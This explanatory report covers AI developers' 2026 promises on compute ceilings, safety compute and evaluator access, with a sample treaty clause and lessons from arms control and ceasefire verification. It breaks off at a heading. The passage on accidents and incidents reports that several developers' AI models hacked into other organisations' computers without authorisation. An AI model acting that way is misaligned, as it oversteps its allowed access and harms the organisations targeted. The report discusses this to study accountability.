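# Investigating and deterring breaches of AI developers' agreements on compute and model access

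## What do AI developers promise about compute and model access, and when is a promise broken?

A few companies, most of them American, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. During 2026 several of these developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, and some of their leaders began to argue that the industry should advance more slowly. Promises followed, as did proposals for binding agreements between developers. Under any such agreement, somebody has to notice suspected cheating, report it, investigate it and, if the suspicion holds up, impose a penalty. The parties cannot do this until they know exactly what each of them promised.

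Most of the promises concern compute or access. Compute is the computing power that a developer uses to train or run AI models. Training sets a model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) by running large amounts of data through it. Inference is running the trained model, to answer a customer or, increasingly, to write code and run experiments for the developer itself. Engineers measure the compute used for both in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition. A common estimate of the FLOP needed to train a language model is 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training text takes about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second that achieves 40% of its rating does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so 100,000 such chips would finish this training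 run in about 26 days.

Model access means being able to use a model or examine it, and it comes in degrees. A customer may only be able to type questions into a website. An evaluator may get a version without the usual safeguards, or the records of how the developer trained it. Someone who has the weights has the model itself and can run it on any suitable hardware.

AI developers make four kinds of commitments, which are to limit their compute, reserve compute for safety work, give evaluators or governments access to models, and withhold access from users, their own staff or rivals. News coverage tends not to distinguish between a company's agreements with others, its own announced plans, and the laws its chief executive would like passed. The distinction matters because a competitor has no agreement to invoke when a company drops a plan that it announced only for itself.

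### Ceilings on compute

As of early December 2026, no agreement between AI developers to limit compute appears to be in force, and none of the promises described below includes a figure in FLOP or chip-hours.

Calls for a joint slowdown date back to at least 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause their largest experiments. Anthropic suggested a coordinated pause in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company conceded that a pause by one lab would mostly give the lead to labs that continued. A useful pause would need several well-resourced labs, rules for starting and lifting it, and somebody to oversee it. Anthropic did not supply those rules. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*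 presents the proposal as short on specifics and loosely modelled on treaties on intermediate-range missiles. In the same article, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that it was a genuine call to slow down.

More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies have also signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI research. It does not ask for a pause or commit its signers to any limit. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows from the signers' published comments that they agree on little else. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks having a plan is better than panicking. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer that the labs design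 the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Limits on the rate of progress are part of the second step, and Amodei wrote that some forms of that coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, so the essay contains no promise to use less compute.

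Some developers have temporarily slowed down, but when a company starts and ends a pause on its own, there is no agreement to breach. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (PYMNTS) quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents.

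The closest thing to a limit came on 30 November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic was already taking. The principles are risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and thresholds that block more capable models unless safety improves to match. The table lists some of them alongside Anthropic's own steps, drawing on Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

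| Subject | What Amodei wants the law to require | What Anthropic has announced for itself |
|---|---|---|
| AI that improves AI | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve later ones | A wait of 14 days, as an experiment; safety and security work is exempt |
| Outside evaluators | Employee-like access at frontier companies | Work with embedded evaluators has begun |
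| Training of more capable models | No training past set capability thresholds without matching safety gains | Pre-training of the next model moved from November to January at the earliest |
| Release of models | Regulators may block it | No general release of new frontier models until the filters against misuse improve |

The 14-day wait comes closest to a limit on AI-run AI research. It is a compute commitment only because it restricts what a developer may use its compute for, and it does not limit the amount. During the fourteen days, Anthropic could have its previous model do the same research on as many chips as it liked. A breach would also be hard to establish. Someone would have to know whether the model "advances the frontier of capabilities", whether a given job served capability or safety, and when training ended, which is not obvious for a model trained in several rounds. Under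 the published wording, Anthropic decides all of this itself.

Critics have objected that the 14-day wait is too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposes that a loss of control is six model generations away. Six 14-day waits would then delay it by 84 days, on the generous assumption that nothing else advances in the meantime. He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the 60 to 90 days unless its competitors do. His complaint about length is fair, but a 90-day wait with the same undefined terms would be no easier to check. Parekh adds that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments, and Amodei writes of steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Anthropic could therefore end them at any time without breaking a promise.

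### Compute reserved for safety work

The best-known promise of this kind dates from July 2023, when OpenAI set up a team to work on alignment, or making very capable future systems behave as their developers intend. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike said publicly that the team had at times struggled for compute. Later that month Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* lists the disbanding of safety-focused teams among the reasons for the rift between the company's commercial side and its safety researchers.

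That probably broke the spirit of the promise, but nobody outside OpenAI could have proved a breach. OpenAI never published the base, which was the amount of compute it had "secured" by July 2023, and "secured" could cover chips already running or chips under contract for later years. The base also stayed fixed as OpenAI grew. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in 2023, it owed 20, which would be only 2% of its stock once that stock reached 1,000 units. The promise set no schedule within its four years, so OpenAI could have delivered 5% of the base each year, or almost nothing until the last year, which ends in July 2027. There was also no rule for what counted. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests could be classed as alignment work or as product development.

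OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its compute costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This figure is similar to the one in OpenAI's 2023 promise, but it is the running cost of monitoring the company's systems and doesn't fulfil any part of that promise.

### Access for evaluators and governments

Developers have made more promises about access. In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk of xAI replied, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this reply outlined no specific policy.

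Zvi Mowshowitz says the labs have given evaluators some access, but not the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Even if he is right, it isn't clear that any lab has broken a promise, because "employee-like" doesn't specify which systems evaluators should have access to, and ordinary engineers at AI companies don't have access to everything either.

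The widest promise of access is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) President Trump signed it with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. It has four layers:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity;
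2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems get fixed;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who makes the same check from outside;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the rest.

None of the layers limits compute. Only the external auditor concerns access, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method.

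Press accounts differ on whether the Accord says companies "should" establish the four layers, as Infosecurity Magazine summarizes it, or "must", as Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* has it. The difference matters because "should" ordinarily marks a recommendation, and a company that ignores a recommendation has not broken a promise. The Accord's closing sentence, which Republic World quotes, is firmer: "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Read together, the two passages suggest a general standard for the industry and a promise by the six signatories to meet it. The promise has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. It is also unclear which companies the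 Accord covers. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that the text refers to companies "training and deploying frontier models", a far larger group than the six that signed. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The Accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the companies again. Each company agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement reported by CNA. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes the statement at greater length. In that quotation, the companies also agreed to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls by the same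 date, with the controls themselves to come later. By 31 January 2027, the signatories are to have "minimum internal standards" in place, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

These dates make parts of the Accord testable, such as whether an auditor is under contract on 1 January. "Minimum internal standards" is harder to test until someone defines the minimum. If the Accord states something only as an aim, a company that misses it has not broken a promise.

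The voluntary commitments that the Biden administration collected in 2023, which included external security testing, are a precedent for such promises. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that when a reporter asked 16 signatories after the 2024 election whether they would keep the commitments, only some said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The commitments had no explicit rules, so declining to comment carried little risk.

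Governments have a weaker claim to access than auditors do. In June 2026 the president ordered a scheme that lets officials examine frontier models before release, but the law firm Crowell & Moring describes it as voluntary.

### Access withheld from users, staff and rivals

Anthropic's pause on general releases is a commitment to withhold model access. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has continued to release models in recent months, including updates to its top Mythos and Fable lines. Whether the next update breaks the pause depends on what counts as a "new frontier model" rather than an update.

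OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September over its researchers' safety concerns, but that decision did not commit it to holding back later models. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk remarked that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, though he did not say that xAI would.

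Withholding a model from a developer's own staff is newer. The 14-day wait does this for one purpose, and Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, mainly to prevent theft. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants governments to limit rivals' access by restricting chip sales to China and acting against unauthorised distillation, the training of one company's model on the outputs of another's. These are requests to governments, and no developer appears to have promised another that it will keep a model from a third developer.

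### A sample clause

A compute ceiling that other companies could hold a developer to would have to be more detailed than any of these promises. The following clause and its numbers are illustrative.

> From 1 April to 30 June 2027 each Party shall use no more than 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on covered work. Covered work means (a) training a general-purpose AI model, at every stage, including the generation of training data, and (b) inference by AI systems that carry out research meant to raise the capabilities of future models. Each Party shall count the operations that its chips actually perform, at any numerical precision, on hardware that it or an affiliate owns, rents or uses through others. Exceeding the ceiling by up to 5% is not a breach if the Party reports the excess within ten days and deducts it from its next ceiling. An Auditor whom the Parties appoint jointly shall make the count, and the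 Auditor's figure is final.

Whether a developer has exceeded the compute ceiling depends on how the compute is counted. If the 100,000 chips from the earlier example run covered work for all 91 days at 40% of their rating, they perform about 3.14 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is just under 5% over the ceiling and barely within the tolerance. If the true figure is 42%, the total is 3.30 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the developer is 10% over. If the count uses rated capacity instead of work done, the total is 7.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than two and a half times the ceiling. Two honest engineers could therefore disagree about whether a breach occurred, which is why the clause names one person to make the count.

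Chip-hours would be easier to count than FLOP, because counting them doesn't require knowing how heavily each chip was used. But a limit in chip-hours favors developers who buy the fastest chips, since they can do more computation in each hour.

A developer could also split a large run across two quarters, starting in May, stopping at the ceiling and finishing in July under the next quarter's allowance. The quarterly total is enough if the parties care about the overall pace, but if they care about the size of a single model, they need a second ceiling for each model, with no time limit.

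Part (b) of the definition is the weakest because an AI agent may repair training programs for both safety and capability experiments, and the logs would show much the same computation for each. The parties could count all research by AI agents, which would burden safety work, or exempt safety work and accept disputes over what qualifies. Anthropic chose the exemption for its 14-day wait. In an agreement between competitors, counting all research is probably safer, perhaps with a separate allowance for safety work.

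### Accidents, breaches and incidents

How a breach happened and how much it matters are separate questions. Suppose a scheduling fault leaves an experiment running over a long weekend and takes a developer 8% over the ceiling. This accident is still a breach under the sample clause, because the ceiling applies whatever the cause. If the developer reports it promptly and makes up the excess, the other parties have lost little, and most people would call the breach minor. A report that arrives three days late is also a minor breach.

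A material breach is one serious enough to defeat the purpose of the agreement and release the other parties from it. Training at twice the ceiling in a rented data centre that the developer left out of its logs would qualify. Refusing to give the Auditor the logs would arguably qualify too, even if the true total was below the ceiling, because the other parties could no longer tell whether their own restraint made sense. Minor breaches can also add up to a material one. To avoid arguments about seriousness after a breach, when the parties trust each other least, the drafters would do well to define material breaches in advance. They could include any concealment, any use of compute more than 25% over the ceiling, or a third minor breach within a year.

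AI incidents, in which a model behaves harmfully or without authorisation, are a separate category. There were many in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents including OpenAI's intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, and hacks by Anthropic's models of three organisations, by Google's Gemini of three companies and by Meta's Muse of one. Some of these incidents may have broken laws or the companies' own policies, but none breached the Accord, because they all happened before anyone signed it.

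A similar hack today would be a harder case. Under the first layer, companies are to have controls meant to stop their models from hacking or from getting into computer systems "in unintended ways". This could be read as a promise about results, which would make every hack a breach, but the grammar better fits a promise to have controls. On that second reading, a hack is only evidence that the controls were missing or poor, and a company whose model hacks a system despite good controls has kept its promise. The December dates also support this reading, since the companies have until 31 January to put even minimum standards in place.

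A breach can also happen without an incident. If an Anthropic researcher used the company's newest model to work on its successor's training code ten days after the newest model finished training, that would break the 14-day wait, even if the model did exactly what the researcher asked.

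## How do arms control treaties handle a suspected violation?

AI developers have no agreement in force to limit compute, so nobody has yet had to investigate a breach of one. But governments have been accusing each other of breaking arms control treaties for more than fifty years. The process can have five stages: the parties exchange data about their weapons, one of them questions something that doesn't fit, inspectors visit the site, somebody decides whether a violation occurred, and the other parties respond. Few treaties provide for all five. Governments have often been good at noticing violations but much worse at agreeing that one had happened and responding to it.

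### Data exchanges and satellites

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, required each government to give the other, twice a year, a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers and their locations. Between lists, each government notified the other when a weapon moved or left service. Each side could also make up to 18 inspections a year to compare the weapons at a base with those on the list. Even a false declaration helps, because it gives inspectors a specific claim to test.

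The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles without requiring inspections. Each side checked on the other with its own satellites and other intelligence equipment, which diplomats call national technical means. The treaty barred each side from interfering with the other's equipment or deliberately hiding things from it.

This worked partly because the treaty limited large objects in fixed places. A big radar deep inside a country can help guide interceptor missiles, whereas one on the border, facing outward, is mostly useful for early warning. Article VI(b) therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a party's territory and facing outward, and a satellite could photograph both where a radar was and which way it faced.

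### Questions in a consultative commission

Satellite photographs can leave it unclear whether a country has violated a treaty. The ABM Treaty set up the Standing Consultative Commission to address such questions. It was an early example of a consultative commission, a standing body in which the parties to a treaty raise and discuss compliance concerns. Under Article XIII, the two governments were to use the commission to discuss doubts about compliance and situations that either side found ambiguous, and to provide information voluntarily. The commission had one delegation from each country and no neutral chair, so it could not reach a finding that one side rejected. It also could not impose sanctions (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). It met in private, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

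Despite its apparent weakness, the commission settled many disputes that the public never heard about, according to its defenders. Some evidence supports this. An American commentary in *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, the Federation of American Scientists' online copy of the treaty, covers the commission's early years. According to the commentary, in every case that the United States had raised, either the Soviet activity stopped or further information resolved the concern.

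One of these cases concerned the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet air-defence missile. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence noticed the radar operating during ballistic missile tests. The treaty banned testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode" but did not define the phrase. The United States raised the matter in the commission in 1975, and the activity stopped soon afterwards. The two sides later agreed on a definition, which FAS's *Standing Consultative Commission* reproduces. It excluded radars that were being used for their ordinary purpose when a missile happened to cross their field of view. The two sides were to take any remaining doubts back to the commission.

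The commission also handled complaints under a companion agreement on offensive missiles. In 1976 the Soviet Union acknowledged there that it had fallen behind in dismantling old missile launchers, and it finished the work within months. The United States had put shelters over its missile silos during construction, which blocked the view from above. After the Soviets complained, the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller.

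This evidence is limited because the commentary is by one of the two parties and covers only that party's complaints. Witnesses at the U.S. Senate (1979) hearing on the commission's record included Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, who was describing his own work. Still, the SA-5 settlement produced a written definition, which is hard to dismiss. Private consultation seems to have worked for disputes over vague wording and small overruns, at a time when neither side wanted to lose the treaty.

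It did much less well with a large, deliberate violation. In the middle of 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. The United States took the matter to the commission that year. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted anywhere. Nobody disputed where the radar stood, so the argument turned on its purpose, which a photograph of an unfinished building could not settle. (An exemption for safety research in a compute agreement would invite the same argument.)

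The commission could not resolve the dispute, and in 1985 the American government declared the radar a violation. In 1987 the Soviet Union let members of the US Congress visit the site and then stopped construction, but it still did not admit a breach. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* includes draft instructions for the American delegation to the treaty's third five-year review, in 1988. The delegation was to press for the radar's dismantlement but not to negotiate on the outstanding issues. The United States also refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood.

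In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his country's legislature that the radar violated the treaty. The Soviet Union then dismantled it. The admission came six years after a few satellite passes had revealed the radar. Mikhail Gorbachev's wish for new agreements probably did more to bring about the admission than anything said in the commission.

### Inspections on demand

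The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has much stronger procedures. It bans chemical weapons entirely and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements it, and an Executive Council of 41 member states oversees that work.

A member that suspects another of a violation can begin by sending it a question through the Council. Under the treaty text in FAS's *Article IX*, the Council must forward the question within 24 hours, and the suspected state must answer within ten days. If the answer is inadequate, the member that asked can ask again, and the Council may have a group of experts examine the available information. If the matter is still unresolved after 60 days, the member that asked can request a special session of all the members.

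A state must reply by these deadlines, but its reply may not resolve the suspicion. In 2021, several countries questioned Russia about the poisoning of opposition leader Alexei Navalny with the nerve agent Novichok (The Moscow Times, 2021). Russia had invited OPCW inspectors, but the visit never took place. The organisation's head blamed Russia's conditions, which were stricter than other countries', according to TRT World's *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia to come clean on chemical weapons*.

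Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024, and European governments later concluded that another toxin, epibatidine, had killed him. Five of them formally asked Russia for clarification on 5 March 2026. Russia answered on 13 March, within the time limit, and France followed up on 4 May (OPCW, *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)*, 2026). In a statement to the Council, Germany (2026) accused Russia of running a second, undeclared chemical weapons programme. Russia called the accusations absurd and argued that epibatidine falls outside the Convention (Kyiv Post, *‘Absurd Insinuations’*). No judge has ruled on that argument, but it is weak because the Convention covers any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose, even one its lists don't name. In July the European Union imposed its own sanctions on six Russians (Adnkronos, *Russia, EU sanctions six individuals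 involved in Navalny poisoning*, 2026).

A member that suspects a violation can also demand a challenge inspection without first asking questions. This is a short-notice inspection of any place in the other state, declared or not, and that state has no right to refuse it. The timetable below combines Article IX with the more detailed rules in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

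| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| Within 12 hours of receiving the request | The Executive Council may vote to stop the inspection |
| At least 12 hours before the inspectors land | The OPCW's head tells the suspected state which site they will inspect |
| Within 12 hours after they land | The state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 36 hours after they land | The state brings the inspectors to the site's perimeter |
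| Within 108 hours after they land | The state lets them inside |
| 84 hours | Maximum length of the inspection, unless the state agrees to more |
| Within 72 hours of their return | The inspectors submit a preliminary report |

The Council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, vote to do so because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If the members do nothing, the inspection goes ahead. If the rule instead required a vote to approve the inspection, the suspected state would need only enough supporters to deny its accuser a majority.

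Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, which lets the state protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The state may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to testing for banned substances and their breakdown products, so that a company doesn't reveal its other formulas. It may also let inspectors enter only a sample of buildings, which they choose. In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors must assess in their final report how well the state cooperated. Challenge inspections of data centres would need similar rules, since AI developers also have secrets that inspectors don't need to see.

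OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) states that no member had requested a challenge inspection since 1997. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* reports the same in its account of the 2026 accusation against Russia. In a speech to the Council in October 2025, the head of the OPCW (2025) reminded members that only they, not the organisation's staff, can start an investigation.

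Several features of the procedure may explain their reluctance. An accuser has to submit the information behind its suspicion, which may expose intelligence sources. If the Council decides that the request was abusive, the accuser may also have to pay some of the costs. An inspection that finds nothing would help a guilty state. At an undeclared site, five days can pass between the notice and the inspectors' entry. Inspectors can monitor the exits in the meantime, but they may not search people or private cars leaving the site. The chemist Marc-Michael Blum told Meduza that an inspection in the Navalny case would probably achieve little, because an ordinary laboratory could have made the toxin and removed the traces before anyone arrived.

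Members have preferred less confrontational missions that the host country invites or accepts, and the OPCW has carried these out in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The organisation still trains inspectors for challenge inspections, but by May 2025, 51 members had not designated the airport or other point of entry that the treaty requires for them.

In North Korea's case, the inspectors themselves made the demand. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA's samples suggested several operations over three years, and so probably more plutonium. American satellite images showed two undeclared sites that seemed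 to hold waste from this work, and samples from them could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made.

On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. On 12 March it announced it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board, which can decide by majority vote, found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and referred the case to the UN Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to reconsider leaving but imposed no penalty. China, which can veto the Council's resolutions, abstained.

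North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and new reactors, and the agreement put off the disputed inspection for years. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the IAEA never carried out the special inspection. The inspectors had caught a false declaration within months and the board had acted quickly, but neither could make North Korea open the sites, and the Security Council chose not to try to force it to.

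### Who decides that a violation took place?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had no board that could vote on the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In its early years, inspectors could check compliance in detail. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used radiation detectors to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. But inspections ended in 2001, after the two sides had destroyed their declared missiles.

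Russia began testing the 9M729, a cruise missile, later that decade. According to the American director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, the tests took advantage of a treaty exception that allowed a party to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

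The United States raised its concerns with Russia in 2013 and announced in July 2014 that Russia was violating the treaty. It did not publicly name the missile until late 2017, partly to protect its intelligence sources. The treaty's consultative commission met in 2016 and 2017 without resolving the dispute. Russia denied the violation and accused the United States of other breaches, such as deploying a missile-defence launcher in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles.

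In December 2018 the United States, supported by its NATO allies, declared Russia in material breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and gave it 60 days to comply. In January 2019 Russia displayed the container and launcher of the disputed missile, the 9M729, and said its range was 480 kilometres. American officials did not attend, because nobody can determine a missile's range by looking at a parked launcher. On 2 February the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Withdrawal freed the United States to build similar missiles, but Russia kept the 9M729.

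An agreement with many members can reach a finding even if the accused party rejects it. In 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to let the OPCW's staff identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The investigators concluded in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in March 2017. Syria denied the attacks throughout but had no veto, and in April 2021 the members suspended its voting rights by 87 votes to 15.

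The suspension of Syria's rights was a mild penalty, and it came four years after the attacks. It lasted until 2026, more than a year after the government responsible fell. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) stresses that restoring those rights does not certify Syria's declaration as complete, and that the inspections continue.

### Reciprocal suspension and snapback

Under New START, the parties responded in kind. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia told the United States it would not let American inspectors back in, and in November it called off a meeting of the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission on resuming inspections. The United States declared Russia non-compliant in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the next month. The United States then withheld its own data and notifications. This response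 was proportionate and would have been easy to reverse, but it did not bring back the inspections. The treaty expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note. Its inspections and commission ended too, and no successor appears to be in force.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to make the response automatic. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran later cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. The negotiators' solution was a snapback, a rule that restores suspended sanctions automatically unless the parties agree to stop it. It had five steps:

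1. A party that believed another was breaking the deal took its complaint to a joint commission of the parties, which had 15 days to resolve it.
2. The foreign ministers could then have another 15 days. A three-member advisory board could also give a non-binding opinion, which the commission had five days to consider.
3. If the complaint was still unresolved and the complaining party considered the breach significant, it could notify the Security Council.
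4. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted.
5. If the Council did not adopt one, all the old sanctions came back.

Any permanent member could veto the resolution in the fourth step, so the veto favoured sanctions. The procedure would take about 65 days unless the parties agreed to extend the early steps.

The process took far longer in practice. The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began openly exceeding its limits in 2019. Britain, France and Germany started the deal's complaints procedure in January 2020 but went on negotiating for years. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger the snapback, but most members of the UN Security Council held that it could not invoke a deal it had left, and the Council took no action. By mid-2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, against a limit of 3.67%. The three European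 governments notified the Council on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the snapback provision expired.

On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the nine votes it needed, so it failed without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions' return by six months also got four votes. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

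The rule worked as its designers intended, but the dispute continued. Iran, Russia and China declared the snapback legally void, partly because they thought the Europeans had not followed the complaints procedure properly. Russia and China are among the countries whose cooperation matters most to the sanctions, and neither accepts that it has to apply them. The snapback could also only restore all the sanctions together, which probably helps explain why the three European governments waited six years to use it, though they had known about Iran's breaches since 2019.

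## How do ceasefire monitors handle a suspected violation?

Ceasefire monitors may get dozens of complaints in a day, about a shot across the front line, a truck in a forbidden zone or a shell that hit a village, whereas arms control inspectors deal with a few large suspicions, sometimes years apart. Monitors also have less time than inspectors, because a side that thinks it is under attack may shoot back within minutes. PILPG's *Key Concepts Ceasefire Verification and Monitoring*, a training text from a group that gives legal advice in peace talks, assumes that the parties will violate every ceasefire, so the monitors' job is to manage the violations and restore compliance.

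### From monitoring to dispute resolution

The United Nations' *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022) separates several activities that people often lump together as "monitoring". It warns that none of the terms has a fixed definition, so the parties should agree on their own. Suppose that someone shells a village after a ceasefire has banned heavy weapons from the area:

1. **Monitoring.** Observers, cameras or residents report explosions. Passive monitors only collect such reports, while active monitors have the staff and the access to check them.
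2. **Verification.** A team visits the village, finds craters and shell fragments, and confirms that someone used a banned weapon.
3. **Investigation.** Specialists work out where the shell came from, who fired it and on whose orders. This is the stage that can lead to attribution, a finding that names the party responsible.
4. **Reporting.** The team sends its findings to the body that oversees the ceasefire. Rules agreed in advance settle who else may see them and which names stay confidential.
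5. **Dispute resolution.** Representatives of the parties decide what to do, such as moving a gun back or disciplining an officer.

It helps to keep verification separate from investigation, because a team can often confirm that something happened long before anyone can prove who did it. Investigators usually leave it to an oversight body to review their results and assign blame.

Most mechanisms have local teams, regional committees above them and a principal committee at the top. The local team tries to settle a complaint first and passes it up only if it can't. Disputes about what the agreement means usually go to a higher political body. The committees decide by consensus or by majority vote, and some agreements give an outside party the deciding vote. The United Nations calls such mechanisms "enablers, at best", since a ceasefire lasts only if the parties want it to.

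Govinda Clayton and Valerie Sticher give three reasons in *The Logic of Ceasefires in Civil War* why monitoring should still help. First, attributing a violation makes it more politically damaging for the violator, who can no longer blame the other side. Second, monitors can tell accidents from intended breaches, which makes it less likely that one soldier's mistake restarts the war. Third, monitors watch for more than violence, so they may give early warning that a party is moving troops or building up supplies under cover of the truce.

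Monitoring can also backfire. A party may break a rule on purpose to find out what the monitors can detect, or whether anyone abroad will object. Monitoring still has the three benefits, but these tests suggest that the parties may learn they can cheat if no one acts on the monitors' reports.

### Four ceasefire mechanisms

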